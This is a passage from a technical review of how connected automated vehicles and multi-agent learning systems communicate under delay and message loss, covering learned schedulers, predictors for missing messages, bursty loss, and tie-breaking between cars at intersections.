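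The 47% also refers to the number of messages, not the amount of data. Each message was longer than a plain state message because it contained the five past speeds, the parameters of the statistical model and the sender's planned speeds for the next second. The saving could be smaller at an intersection, where cars repeatedly stop and set off. Platoon vehicles are easy to predict because they try to match each other's speed.

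### Sending when it would change a decision

A fixed tolerance δ allows the same error whether two cars are about to meet or one has already left, although a half-metre error matters only in the first case. Jarne Ornia and Mazo (2022), in *Robust Event-Driven Interactions in Cooperative Multi-agent Learning*, instead calculate a separate tolerance for each situation, based on how much reward the team would lose by using an outdated state.

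One method starts from a trained policy and its Q-function, which gives the expected total reward of taking an action in a given state and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose the agents are still acting on the joint state *x* that they last communicated. The tolerance Γ(*x*) is the largest distance the true state can be from *x* while the value of the chosen action stays within α of the best action's value. An agent sends only when its own state has moved further than Γ(*x*) from the state it last sent.

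Each step then costs at most α in expected reward. With the discount factor γ, the total loss is at most α(1 + γ + γ² + …) = α/(1 − γ). (The paper's formula has an extra factor of γ, which makes little difference when γ is close to 1.)

They tested the method on a game in which two agents have to catch a third on a 10 × 10 grid. With α = 0.4, the two agents sent 11% fewer messages per game and earned the same average reward, 2.72. With α = 0.5, they sent 22% fewer, but the reward fell by 40% to 1.62. The guarantee was too loose to be useful, since at α = 0.4 it allowed a loss of more than 16.

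Each agent in this game kept using the others' last reported states until it received new ones. With constant-velocity prediction, the same tolerance could apply to the distance between the true and predicted states, which would probably exceed it less often. Calculating the tolerance is a major obstacle for driving because it requires checking many possible joint states, and their number grows quickly with each additional car.

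### Learning whom to tell: IntNet

A learned scheduler can control communication without an explicit threshold. *IntNet* (Parada, Yu and Angeloudis, 2026) combines such a scheduler with intention messages. Each simulated car scans its surroundings with 64 lidar-like rays that reach 80 m, and can exchange messages with cars up to 60 m away. It can speed up, slow down, keep its speed or change lanes.

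The cars communicate twice before each decision. In the first round, each car sends a learned summary of what it observes, together with the probabilities its policy gave each action at the previous step. In the second, it sends the probabilities it expects to give each action over the next two steps.

To predict its future actions, a car uses a network that predicts its next observation from its current one and the other cars' action probabilities. It applies its policy to the predicted observation, then repeats the process for the next step. The intention message is a forecast of what the policy will do, so it can change if the situation develops differently. Looking more than two steps ahead made the results worse in a preliminary lane-merging test, probably because prediction errors build up.

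In each round, the scheduler selects which pairs of cars exchange messages, marking those pairs with a 1 in a table and all others with a 0. A graph attention network in the receiving car then gives more weight to the messages that matter most for the car's decision. The cars learn the policy by reinforcement learning and, at the same time, train the observation predictor on what they observe while driving.

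The comparison included cars without communication and three existing methods for learned communication. In CommNet, agents share learned messages. IC3Net adds a gate that decides when to communicate, and MAGIC adapts who communicates with whom. These methods share information about states but not intentions. The table gives the share of 100 test episodes in which every CAV reached its destination:

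| Method | Intersection | Highway | Lane merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 65.3 ± 8.4% | 62.6 ± 3.6% | 10.3 ± 6.4% |
| CommNet | 41.0 ± 8.2% | 64.1 ± 8.4% | 26.3 ± 7.6% |
| IC3Net | 70.7 ± 6.3% | 59.5 ± 6.1% | 10.5 ± 8.3% |
| MAGIC | 75.4 ± 6.7% | 77.6 ± 8.1% | 66.1 ± 10.1% |
| IntNet | 89.7 ± 5.9% | 97.1 ± 2.6% | 93.2 ± 9.9% |

IntNet did best everywhere, but its lead over MAGIC was smallest at the intersection. CommNet did worse there than no communication, so learned messages can also hurt performance. Parada and colleagues did not test IntNet with only the intentions removed, so the table does not show how much of IntNet's lead comes from sharing them.

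They also increased the number of cars at the intersection and measured the share of episodes with at least one collision:

| Cars | IntNet | IC3Net |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 1.1 ± 1.5% | 2.2 ± 1.8% |
| 6 | 1.7 ± 1.6% | 8.6 ± 3.5% |
| 8 | 3.5 ± 4.5% | 12.3 ± 5.1% |
| 10 | 5.2 ± 5.1% | 15.4 ± 7.4% |

The ranges overlap slightly with eight and ten cars, but IntNet had fewer collisions in every test with four or more cars, so the advantage is probably real. MAGIC would have been a harder comparison than IC3Net, since it did better in the first table.

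With the scheduler, the cars used 41% of the possible links and succeeded in 88.2 ± 5.8% of episodes, compared with 86.3 ± 5.1% when they used all links. The difference is well within the spread, so dropping more than half of the links had no measurable effect on success. The cars communicated most as they approached the intersection. Once most of them were leaving, the remaining links were mainly between cars still inside the intersection.

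Using fewer links does not necessarily mean fewer transmissions. A radio broadcast reaches every car in range, so a sender can skip a broadcast only when none of them needs the message. If a car has three neighbours and each link is in use 41% of the time, independently of the others, it could skip 0.59³ ≈ 21% of its broadcasts. The true saving could be larger, because the links in IntNet tend to be in use or idle at the same time.

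Cooperative awareness messages are broadcasts of this kind. Under the ETSI standard, each car sends them to all stations within direct range, and receivers do not forward them. A sender can reach fewer cars by lowering its transmission power, which the US standard requires when the channel is busy. But lower power cuts off the most distant receivers first, and a fast car still far away may need the warning most. For broadcasts, letting each receiver choose which neighbours to consider is more practical, as Amiri's policy does with its four slots.

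A scheduler on the road would also have to handle late and missing messages, which the IntNet tests did not include. The paper does not explain how separate cars would agree on the table of links without first exchanging information.

### How often vehicles decide

How fresh a message needs to be also depends on how often the receiver acts on it. The policy of Fan and colleagues chooses between Stop and Go ten times per second. The policy in *Learning to control and coordinate mixed traffic through robot vehicles* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) has the same two actions but chooses only once per second. A CAV starts to apply this policy 30 m before the intersection. At 10 m/s, it moves 10 m between decisions and makes about three decisions before reaching the intersection.

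Sending once per second is enough for this policy because most of the information it needs changes slowly. Stopped CAVs report how long they have waited and how long the queue is in their direction. Each CAV uses its own sensors to detect which parts of the intersection are occupied. The messages can therefore take up to a second to arrive. In simulations of real intersections in Colorado Springs, waiting times were mostly shorter than with traffic lights when at least 60% of the vehicles were CAVs.

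That result is about traffic flow and does not show that deciding once per second is safe. The policy only decides whose turn it is and relies on faster systems to prevent crashes. A separate rule keeps a CAV from entering while a vehicle on a conflicting path is inside the intersection, and the simulator's built-in collision avoidance can brake at any time.

Cars that make decisions infrequently may still need frequent messages. If cars send and decide once per second each, at unrelated times, the newest message is on average 0.5 s old when a car uses it, excluding transmission delay. If they send ten times per second instead, the average age falls to 0.05 s.

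Cars could get fresh information from one message per second if they all sent just before the decision, but then they would all transmit at once. The European rules prevent this by having each car start its checks at a random time that isn't synchronised with a clock.

A neighbour may also brake just after the policy makes a decision. The neighbour's next message could arrive within 0.2 s, but a policy that runs once per second may not use it for most of another second. Automatic braking can respond sooner. If a building hides the neighbour, though, the braking system also depends on messages, and they have to arrive often enough for braking even when one per second would be enough for the policy.

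## Late and lost messages: hold the last state, extrapolate it, or learn a predictor

Even frequent messages leave gaps when some of them arrive late or not at all. Suppose car B last reported that it was 30 m from the conflict zone and moving at 10 m/s, and car A has received nothing from B since. A's policy still needs some input for B at every decision. There are five main options:

| Option | What A's policy receives | What it assumes | How it fails |
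|---|---|---|---|
| Blank the input | zeros, or a marker for missing data | the policy can interpret a blank | the policy acts as if B were not there |
| Hold the last state | B at 30 m | B has hardly moved | B is closer than 30 m |
| Extrapolate at constant velocity | B at 30 m, less 10 m per second of silence | B has kept its speed | B has braked, sped up or turned |
| Run a learned predictor | a network's estimate of B's state | B behaves like the cars in the training data | B does something rare |
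| Train the policy to tolerate loss | the old record, often with its age | losses on the road resemble those in training | the silence outlasts any in training |

If B brakes at 4 m/s², constant-velocity prediction is off by less than 20 cm after 0.3 s without a new message, but by 17.5 m after 3 s. The choice between these options therefore matters most when the gap between messages is long.

Blanking a lost message is risky if the policy can't tell a missing message from an empty road. This is probably why Amiri's cars collided more often at 70% message loss than cars that had never had a radio. A separate input for the age of the last message would let a policy tell the two apart.

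### Scattered losses and long silences

How long B stays silent depends on more than the loss rate. If each message goes missing independently with probability *p*, a run of losses that has begun lasts exactly *k* messages with probability *p*^(*k*−1)(1 − *p*). The average length of a run is therefore

Σₖ *k* *p*^(*k*−1)(1 − *p*) = 1/(1 − *p*).

| Loss rate | Average run of losses | Duration at ten messages per second | Runs of five or more |
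|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 messages | 0.11 s | 0.01% |
| 50% | 2 messages | 0.2 s | 6% |
| 90% | 10 messages | 1 s | 66% |

But a building on the corner can cause many losses in a row, because once it blocks the radio path between two cars, the path stays blocked until they have moved. If the path is blocked while B drives from 50 m to 10 m before the crossing at 10 m/s, A misses 40 messages in a row. If losses were independent at a rate of 10%, the chance of losing 40 given messages in a row would be 10⁻⁴⁰.

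*Distributed Algorithm for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections* (2017) treats obstructed radio channels as the most frequent cause of failure and sets no limit on how many messages in a row a car can miss. It adds a special message for handling failures. This message must get through at least once before the cars start to coordinate.

The standard model of bursty loss, the Gilbert–Elliott channel, switches between a good state, in which most messages arrive, and a bad state, in which most are lost. Suppose the good state lasts 180 messages on average and delivers them all, while the bad state lasts 20 on average and delivers none. The overall loss rate is 10%, as in the first row of the table, but the average silence now lasts 2 s. If B brakes at 4 m/s² throughout such a silence, constant-velocity prediction is off by about 8 m at the end of it. With independent losses at the same rate,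 the error would typically be less than 10 cm.

We can therefore tell little about safety from a figure such as "10% packet loss" unless we also know how the losses cluster. Fan and colleagues found that even when losses were independent, performance didn't worsen steadily as the loss rate rose, because the harm depends on consecutive losses and on how the vehicle moves during them.

Bursts of message loss also weaken the simplest remedy, sending everything twice. Bansal and Gangwani (2026) tested this in *AgentComm-Bench* with four simulated agents on a 20 × 20 grid. A coordinator radioed each agent its next waypoint. The agents reached 96.7% of their waypoints when every message arrived and 3.6% when none did.

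| Type of loss | Copies sent | Waypoints reached at 40% loss | Waypoints reached at 80% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | one | 55.0% | 10.0% |
| Independent | two | 86.1% | 21.9% |
| Bursts | one | 58.3% | 8.3% |
| Bursts | two | 68.3% | 17.5% |

If each copy of a message is lost independently with probability *p*, both are lost with probability *p*², so a loss rate of 40% falls to 16%. But in a burst of losses, whatever destroys one copy usually destroys the other. The second copy also uses radio capacity, and the test did not model the congestion this would add where many cars share a channel.

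### When old data is worse than none

In another of Bansal and Gangwani's tasks, four agents each detected objects in their own quarter of the grid and combined their maps. Stale maps from the other agents cut the detection score from 95.8 to 14.0 out of 100, while agents that ignored each other stayed at 95.8.

This happened because the agents combined the maps by keeping every object that appeared in any of them, so newer maps could not remove an outdated object. The agents gained nothing from sharing in this task even when the data was fresh, so the test could only reveal harm. But at an intersection, if A holds B's last state after B has driven away, A may similarly keep yielding to a car that is no longer there.

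Extrapolating for too long can also do harm. *Semantic-aware Digital Twins for Resilient Service Coverage in Low-Altitude Economy Networks* (Lai, Tsai and Han, 2026) simulated drones that had to cover an area together while losing contact for 10 to 50 s at a time. When a drone lost contact, the others estimated its position with damped extrapolation, which starts at the last reported velocity and reduces it by a quarter every second.

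For a drone last seen flying at 15 m/s, constant-velocity extrapolation predicts 450 m of movement in 30 s, while damped extrapolation never predicts more than 15/0.25 = 60 m. In most of the 30-second gaps tested, a constant-velocity Kalman filter had larger and more erratic errors than damped extrapolation.

The drones' coverage score was 2.5 to 3.3 with damped extrapolation, 2.3 to 2.6 when they held the last state, and 0.7 to 1.2 with the Kalman filter. The filter's result is hard to interpret because it was used with a separately trained policy. Damped extrapolation and holding used the same trained policy, and the difference between them was small.

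Damping suits drones that circle over a limited area, since a drone whose messages stop arriving is probably still near its last reported position. But a car approaching an intersection doesn't turn back. After several seconds it has either stopped at the line or driven through, and a damped estimate halfway between the two would be wrong in both cases.

### Four learned-communication models at an intersection

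The lost messages discussed so far have mostly contained quantities that people chose, such as position and speed, but in many multi-agent systems the agents learn what to send. *CAV Unsignalised Intersection Crossing with Unreliable Emergent Communication* (Kontogiorgis and Bouroche, 2024) tests how four such models perform over an unreliable channel. Two of them, CommNet and IC3Net, were also compared with IntNet. The other two are TarMAC, which uses attention, a learned weighting, to direct messages to the agents they concern, and GA-Comm, which uses it to identify which agents affect each other.

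The task was the easy level of Traffic Junction, in which two one-way lanes cross on a 7 × 7 grid with up to five cars. At each step a car either moves forward one cell or brakes. It can see only the cells next to it, and its messages consist of 128 numbers. Kontogiorgis and Bouroche trained all four models on a perfect channel, then added random noise to the messages or replaced lost content with zeros. The table shows the share of episodes without a collision:

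| Condition | CommNet | IC3Net | GA-Comm | TarMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect channel | 99.76% | 99.63% | 99.68% | 91.42% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.5 | 99.66% | 99.51% | 99.58% | 91.08% |
| Uniform noise between 0 and 0.5 | 99.67% | 99.44% | 99.67% | 91.39% |
| Lost messages and parts of messages | 94.89% | 98.86% | 90.71% | 91.41% |

Noise made almost no difference, but loss did. GA-Comm's collision rate rose from 0.3% to 9.3% of episodes, and CommNet's from 0.2% to 5.1%.

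The study gives the loss in the last row as 0.12, which understates it. That figure multiplies a 30% chance that a car receives nothing by a 40% chance that any single number is missing. If both kinds of loss act at once, 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58% of the content is lost. CommNet's results fit this reading, since it scored almost the same, 95.19%, with only the 30% loss of whole messages. It scored 92.10% when 60% of whole messages were lost, and 98.88% when 40% of the numbers were lost at random but no whole messages were.

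IC3Net probably performed better because it has a gate that controls whether agents communicate. A closed gate produces zeros, just as a lost message does, so its training included blank messages. This supports blanking the input when a message is lost, provided the policy has learned to handle blanks.

TarMAC's performance hardly changed under any disturbance. Kontogiorgis and Bouroche suggest that its design makes it robust, but TarMAC may have made little use of the messages, which would also explain why it did worst on a perfect channel. A test without communication could have settled this, but the study did not include one. The study also trained each model only once, so the ranking could change with another random seed.

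### Why physics cannot extrapolate a learned message

Velocity is the rate at which position changes, so *p* + *v*τ is a sensible estimate for any car, whatever software it runs. But a learned message uses whatever encoding improved the reward during training, and nothing requires one of its numbers to represent a position or another to be that position's rate of change. A second training run could encode the same traffic situation differently.

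A learned message can also change abruptly while the car moves smoothly, for instance when the sender detects a pedestrian or revises its plan. Some messages contain no quantities. The messages in *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) consist of the sender's last action and 32 variables, each of which takes one of 32 categories. The categories are unordered labels, so the receiver can't extrapolate a trend from them.

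When a learned message is missing, the receiver can leave it blank, hold the last one, or predict it with a network that has learned how such messages follow one another. A car could avoid part of the problem by sending its position and speed along with the learned message. The receiver could then extrapolate the car's position at constant velocity and would need a network only to predict the learned message.

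### Three learned predictors

Three predictors from 2026 fill in missing messages for policies trained on a perfect channel. None of the studies tested its predictor at an intersection, and only one included a baseline close to constant velocity.

That one is the filter by Mednikov and Gal, published in May. Its motion model is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a neural network that carries a memory *h* from one step to the next. It predicts how much the neighbour's state *x* will change:

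*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + GRU(*x*ₜ, *h*ₜ).

The GRU learns from delay-free recordings made late in the policy's training, when the agents already behave consistently. A Kalman filter then corrects its predictions whenever a message arrives. If several messages arrive together, the filter processes them in the order they were sent. The policy stays unchanged. For a delay of six steps, the calculation takes about 7 ms, short enough for a policy that decides every 100 ms.

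The baseline was the Kalman filter described earlier, which predicts that the neighbour will gradually slow down from its last velocity. It performed about as well as the learned model only where the motion was simple. When agents had to balance an object, it helped slightly, but less than the learned model. A car following a lane also moves simply, so this filter would probably do fairly well at an intersection.

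The two tasks most like traffic were Spread, in which agents divide landmarks between them, and Tag, in which some agents chase others. The GRU's prediction error stayed highest on these tasks, which Mednikov and Gal attributed to the other agents' intentions. A predictor at an intersection would have the same difficulty with a waiting car that may or may not set off. On both tasks, Mednikov and Gal compared their filter with another learned method, which performed about equally well, but they gave no result for the simple filter.

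Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, changed what a predictor concentrates on. They started from MARO, an existing method in which a recurrent network predicts how every agent's observation will change and substitutes its predictions for missing messages. MARO gives every recorded step equal weight in training, including random moves that the agents later stop making. The new version, published in July, weights each step in proportion to

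max(0, 1 + λÂ),

where Â is the action's advantage, as in PPO, and λ is set to 1. A step with an advantage of 1 counts twice as much as an average one, and a step with an advantage of −1 or less doesn't count at all.

They tested both versions on five simulated tasks with up to four agents. In HearSee, one agent knows where the target is and the other knows where both agents are. In SimpleSpreadXY-4, each of four agents sees only one of the two coordinates. The rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better:

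| Task | Messages arriving | Equal weights | Weighted by advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HearSee | 100% | −24.4 ± 0.7 | −24.3 ± 1.2 |
| HearSee | 20% | −35.9 ± 4.4 | −26.3 ± 1.2 |
| HearSee | none | −102.6 ± 26.9 | −37.5 ± 2.9 |
| SimpleSpreadXY-4 | 100% | −834 ± 11 | −834 ± 11 |
| SimpleSpreadXY-4 | 20% | −982 ± 18 | −937 ± 16 |
| SimpleSpreadXY-4 | none | −1264 ± 20 | −1134 ± 9 |

A third task showed a smaller gain. In the other two, the equally weighted predictor performed almost as well without messages as with them, so there was little room for improvement.

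The only comparison was between the two versions of MARO. The simulated agents are discs that lose a quarter of their speed to friction at every step, so a short formula might have predicted much of their movement. The results show that the weighting helps a neural network, but without such a formula as a baseline, they don't show whether the task requires a neural network.

At an intersection, the weighting could also make the predictor learn least from the moves that other cars most need to anticipate. A car that brakes for no good reason, or sets off at the wrong moment, makes a move with a negative advantage. Human drivers are a further problem because they have no learned policy from which to calculate advantages.

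### Herald

Hu and colleagues designed their predictor, Herald, published in November, for channels that lose most messages. Each agent runs its own copy, which works in three stages:

1. A tracker summarises the messages received so far, and how long each teammate has been silent, in a memory of fixed size.
2. A predictor uses this summary and any messages that did arrive to reconstruct the missing ones.
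3. The predictor gives each reconstruction a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, which determines how much the policy relies on it.

The underlying policy already uses attention to weight its teammates' messages. Herald adds log *c* to the attention score of a reconstructed message, where *c* is the confidence in the reconstruction. This multiplies the message's weight by *c* before all the weights are scaled to add up to 1. With a confidence of 0.1, a reconstruction has a tenth of the weight before scaling that it would have if the message had arrived. Herald does not change messages that arrive.

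Herald first trains on 240 recorded games in which no messages were lost, and the training program deletes messages from them at random. It then trains in 240 new games in which messages are actually lost, because its mistakes change what the agents do and lead to situations that the recordings don't contain. Without this second step, the win rate on the "corridor" test map was 5 percentage points lower.

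Hu and colleagues tested Herald in StarCraft battles in which each agent controls one unit. With 90% of messages lost, they compared it with MARO, with another learned predictor called MATCH, and with simpler options. "World model" means letting the agents' own built-in model of the game predict the missing messages, with no measure of confidence. The table shows the share of 1,000 games won:

| Team | No loss | Herald | MATCH | MARO | Hold last message | World model | Leave out lost messages | No messages at all |
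|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 identical units | 81.8% | 79.2% | 75.8% | 76.0% | 76.3% | 36.8% | 74.3% | 51.6% |
| 5 mixed units | 80.8% | 79.3% | 73.6% | 51.2% | 61.4% | 36.0% | 61.9% | 50.6% |
| 3 units | 93.0% | 91.6% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 74.0% | 51.6% | 81.4% | 70.9% |
| 5 units against 6 | 39.3% | 30.1% | 15.2% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 2.5% |
| 6 units, "corridor" | 57.9% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 41.6% | 16.5% | 8.1% | 13.5% | 6.1% |

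On average, agents using Herald kept 92.1% of the win rate they reached when no messages were lost. MATCH kept 76.7%, MARO 64.2%, and leaving out the lost messages 60.1%. By the same calculation, holding the last message kept about 56% and the world model 32%, while agents without any messages kept 44%. MATCH and MARO may do better when the agents are trained together with the predictor, as their designers do, because this test added them to agents that were already trained.

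The world model did worse than no messages at all in four of the five battles. Its errors build up over a long gap between messages, and the policy treats the model's predictions as if they were real messages. A receiver therefore has to stop using predictions once they become unreliable, including constant-velocity predictions.

Herald was not compared with constant-velocity prediction, which could not be applied to its messages. Its advantage over holding the last message is therefore little evidence about cars that send positions and speeds, because constant velocity already removes most of the error of holding when the gaps are short. The losses were also far heavier than in most tests with cars. At 90% independent loss, a silence lasts ten steps on average.

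Herald also worked with bursty losses, although it had trained only on independent ones. But these bursts made the average gap only 1.43 times longer, or about 14 steps at 90% loss, which is still much shorter than the 40 missed messages in the blocked-corner example.

### Training for loss, and keeping to a plan

Another approach is to train the policy with delayed and lost messages. *DCT-MARL* (2025) does this for platoons of connected vehicles. It adds the communication delay and the vehicle's own recent actions to the policy's input, and when links are poor, a learned gate changes which vehicles communicate. In simulation, its platoons were more stable and more comfortable to ride in than those controlled by existing methods.

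The recent actions matter because a late observation shows the situation before those actions took effect. If A learns how far it was from B 0.3 s ago and knows how it has moved since, it can correct for its own movement, but it still doesn't know what B has done. This uncertainty is smaller in a platoon, where all the vehicles try to match each other's speed, than at an intersection, where B may have decided to stop.

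An agent that stops receiving messages can also keep following its last plan. The policy in Koirala and Campbell (2026), *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance*, produces a short sequence of actions at each step. The agent carries out the first action and uses the rest as the starting point for its next plan. If messages stop, it continues with the old plan and can adjust it to what its own sensors detect. The policy was trained to act both with and without messages, but training did not include interruptions in the middle of an episode.

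Each simulated robot could observe only its nearest neighbour. With four robots and working communication, 97% reached their goals without a collision, compared with 31% for a version without communication. In one example, all four still succeeded when messages were missing 75% of the time, but only one succeeded when they were missing 95% of the time. Over 50 random runs at each loss level, the success rate fell gradually as losses increased. Koirala and Campbell also ran the policy on four small wheeled robots without interrupting communication, and the robots swapped places diagonally without colliding.

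Keeping to a plan works if the agents agreed on who goes first before they lost contact. Each one then does what the others expect, even though none of them can confirm it. Keeping to the plan becomes dangerous when something new, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, forces one car to change course and that car can't tell the others.

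## When predicted motion does not settle who goes first

Two cars can know each other's exact positions and speeds and still fail to work out which should cross first. Constant-velocity prediction estimates where a neighbouring car will be if it does not react. At an intersection, the neighbour usually does react, often to the car making the prediction.

### Two cars that both brake and both go

Suppose cars A and B approach on crossing roads, each 42 m from the conflict zone and moving at 10 m/s. Messages arrive instantly and contain no errors. Each car needs 0.9 s to pass through the zone at 10 m/s and can speed up or brake at 4 m/s².

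Once a second, both cars apply the same rule. Each assumes the other will keep its speed and calculates whether, driving at up to 10 m/s, it could leave the zone before the other arrives. If so, it goes, and otherwise it brakes.

| Time | Distance to the zone | Speed | Other car's predicted arrival | Own exit if it goes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 42 m | 10 m/s | in 4.2 s | in 5.1 s | brake |
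| 1 s | 34 m | 6 m/s | in 5.7 s | in 4.5 s | go |
| 2 s | 26 m | 10 m/s | in 2.6 s | in 3.5 s | brake |
| 3 s | 18 m | 6 m/s | in 3.0 s | in 2.9 s | go |
| 4 s | 10 m | 10 m/s | in 1.0 s | in 1.9 s | brake, too late |

Each row describes both cars because their situations are identical. A car needs 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s, so by the end neither can stop in time and both enter the zone together.

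Each car reacts to its prediction in a way that makes the other car's prediction wrong. A brakes because it predicts that B will keep its speed, and B brakes because it predicts the same of A. A second later, each predicts that the other will stay slow, so both speed up. The position estimates are good throughout, and after a full second each car is only 2 m from where the other predicted it would be.

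Adding acceleration to the prediction would not change any of the five decisions. At 1 s, for example, the new prediction would be that the braking neighbour stops well short of the zone, which is an even stronger reason to go.

Both cars also make the same decisions if B starts half a metre further back. If it starts 2 m further back, B still finds a conflict at 3 s, keeps braking and lets A through. Such near-ties may be uncommon in practice. In Amiri's simulation, exact mirror images almost never occurred.

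If the cars decide ten times a second, each brakes only until the other seems slow enough, speeds up briefly and brakes again. The speed that seems slow enough falls as they get closer, so both creep towards the zone without entering it. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a thesis, calls this kind of activity without progress a livelock. In a deadlock, the machines block each other and wait. *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, describes a real standoff in which robotaxis from three companies blocked each other on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, and one repeatedly backed up and moved forward again.

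The loop is a general problem with constant-velocity prediction. Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha showed in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* that it also occurs among agents that can move freely on a plane. When two agents, A and B, are on a collision course, each chooses a new velocity that is safe if the other keeps its old one. But if B's new velocity is safe against A's old one, A's old velocity is also safe against B's new one, so A returns to it. B does the same, and they are on a collision course again.

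Such a loop can cause a heavy vehicle to crash even when the other road user is stationary. *The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem* (Johnson, 2019) simulated a driver who held the accelerator down while heading for a stationary cyclist. A collision-avoidance system braked, released the brakes when the danger seemed to have passed, and had to brake again, and the car eventually hit the cyclist. When the system restricted the car's movements more tightly as it got closer, the car stayed at a safe distance. Limiting acceleration near the zone would likewise let cars A and B stop in time, but they would still need a way to decide who goes first.

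### Ways to break the tie

Van den Berg and colleagues' remedy is for each agent to do half of the avoiding, by choosing the average of its current velocity and one that would avoid the collision without the other's help. They proved that this prevents both collisions and oscillation if the agents pass each other on the same side, which they do if each makes the smallest possible change. According to *Multi-Agent Obstacle Avoidance using Velocity Obstacles and Control Barrier Functions* (2024), later versions reduced oscillation further by treating the two agents asymmetrically.

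Cars in lanes can't choose a side to pass on, so they have to agree on which goes first. If cars A and B split the delay by slowing down equally, they still arrive together. They could create a one-second gap if one arrived half a second earlier and the other half a second later, but only if they agreed on which would arrive earlier.

Researchers often model this choice as a game of chicken, in which each driver can go or yield, as *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes. Two cars with the same policy can break the tie by choosing at random. If each yields with probability *p*, the tie survives a round with probability

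*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

The chance that a tie survives a round is lowest at *p* = ½, where half of all ties survive. After eight rounds, one tie in 256 is left. But each round has to last long enough for each car to find out what the other did. If their information about each other is 0.25 s old, eight rounds take 2 s, and a car at 10 m/s travels 20 m in that time. Fresher messages therefore help settle the order even when better position estimates do not.

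Random choices leave some risk of a collision. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) found that if vehicles signal their intent only through their positions, the best strategy for both sides still leaves some chance of a collision. The paper suggests adding other signals to reduce that chance. A vehicle that always yields avoids the risk, but others can then learn to go first every time.

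Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tried this approach with a real vehicle and 27 pedestrians, who each crossed its path 20 times. The vehicle assumed that the pedestrian would continue in a straight line and calculated when both would reach the point where their paths met. If the times were too close, it chose between full and half speed every half second, with probabilities from a model of the game. The tie broke once one side slowed down and the other did not.

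The straight-line prediction only had to detect the conflict, and the game determined who went first. Pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts, and the vehicle never hit anyone. But it moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, and the pedestrians had to take small steps to match. The model fitted their behaviour best when it treated a collision as no worse for them than a 3 s delay, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would act in front of a fast car.

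Another remedy is to stop cars from reversing their decisions. *Decentralized Opinion-Integrated Decision making at Unsignalized Intersections via Signed Networks* (Varma, Quan and colleagues, 2026) has each simulated car commit to GO or YIELD when it reaches the centre of the intersection and broadcast its choice. A car that commits to GO keeps that commitment until it has left, and one that commits to YIELD reconsiders only once the conflicting car is gone.

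The default order depends on when each car reached the central zone, which the cars also broadcast. Unlike a position, an arrival time does not go out of date, so a late message still contains the right time. A car can go ahead of its turn if its earliest possible crossing would overlap by less than 0.6 s with those of conflicting cars that have committed to GO.

Varma and colleagues tested four driverless cars and reported no collisions. In one scenario, the last car left after 17.20 s with their method and 17.09 s under a strict first-come, first-served rule. When one car started 44 m away instead of 45 m, their method took 12.50 s, while the strict rule still took 17.09 s. At its initial speed of 7 m/s, that car covers 1 m in only 0.14 s, so a slightly outdated position could also change the order, which is harmless only if all the cars agree on the change.

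### A car that may turn, and a driver who hesitates

Now suppose A is driving straight ahead and car C is approaching from the opposite direction. Their paths don't meet if C also goes straight, but they cross if C turns left. C slows from 10 to 6 m/s, which could mean it is about to yield or is slowing for the bend. Constant-velocity prediction keeps C on a straight path, so it finds no conflict in either case.

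A has to check each of C's two possible routes separately and be ready to yield until it can rule out the turn. Averaging the two predicted positions would give a point that is not on either route. For the turn with a 12 m radius calculated earlier, the straight and turning positions are 5.8 m apart after 2 s, so their midpoint is almost 3 m from both.

In the simulation by Mavrogiannis and colleagues, each car assumed that another car was equally likely to turn left, turn right or go straight until that car entered the intersection. In a second set of tests, one car ignored all the others. With two or three cars, those that knew everyone's route tended to collide more often than those that had to consider all the possibilities. Mavrogiannis and colleagues suggest that considering more outcomes made the cars more cautious. Knowing the routes removes some uncertainty, but a car must still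 predict who will yield.

Deciding who goes first is harder when one driver is a hesitant human. Suppose the driver has stopped 5 m from the conflict zone, while vehicle A is 21 m away at 10 m/s and would leave the zone in 3 s. Constant-velocity prediction assumes the stopped car stays put, so A goes first. But if the driver now sets off at 2.5 m/s², the car reaches the zone in 2 s, just before A. To stop in time, A has to start braking within 0.85 s, and by then the other car has moved only 0.9 m.

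The driver may then see A coming and stop again. If A goes whenever the driver stops and brakes whenever the driver starts, they are in the same loop as two automated cars, but A can't end it by exchanging messages.

### How SIGN-MAPPO uses intention messages

The most detailed test of these problems is SIGN-MAPPO, the controller that Fan and colleagues published in October 2026. Its CAVs use a separate check to make their Stop and Go proposals compatible:

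1. Each CAV broadcasts its proposal and the time it made it.
2. Each CAV that wants to go ranks all the Go requests it knows about, including its own. Waiting time counts for 40% of the score, the number of vehicles on its approach for 30%, how that number compares with conflicting approaches for 20%, and closeness to the stop line for 10%.
3. It works down the list and keeps each request that does not conflict with one it has already kept.
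4. If its own request is not among them, or if it would conflict with a human-driven vehicle, it stops.

If all requests fail and the vehicles have been waiting a long time, another check can let one go. This is meant to keep them from waiting for each other forever.

The ranking usually gives identical cars different priorities, because they are unlikely to have waited equally long behind equally long queues. However, a CAV has an exact value for its own waiting time but only the last reported value for another CAV's. If two cars are equal in every respect, each therefore ranks itself first, and both may go. Adding the message age to the recorded waiting time of a stationary car would remove this error, just as constant-velocity prediction corrects an old position.

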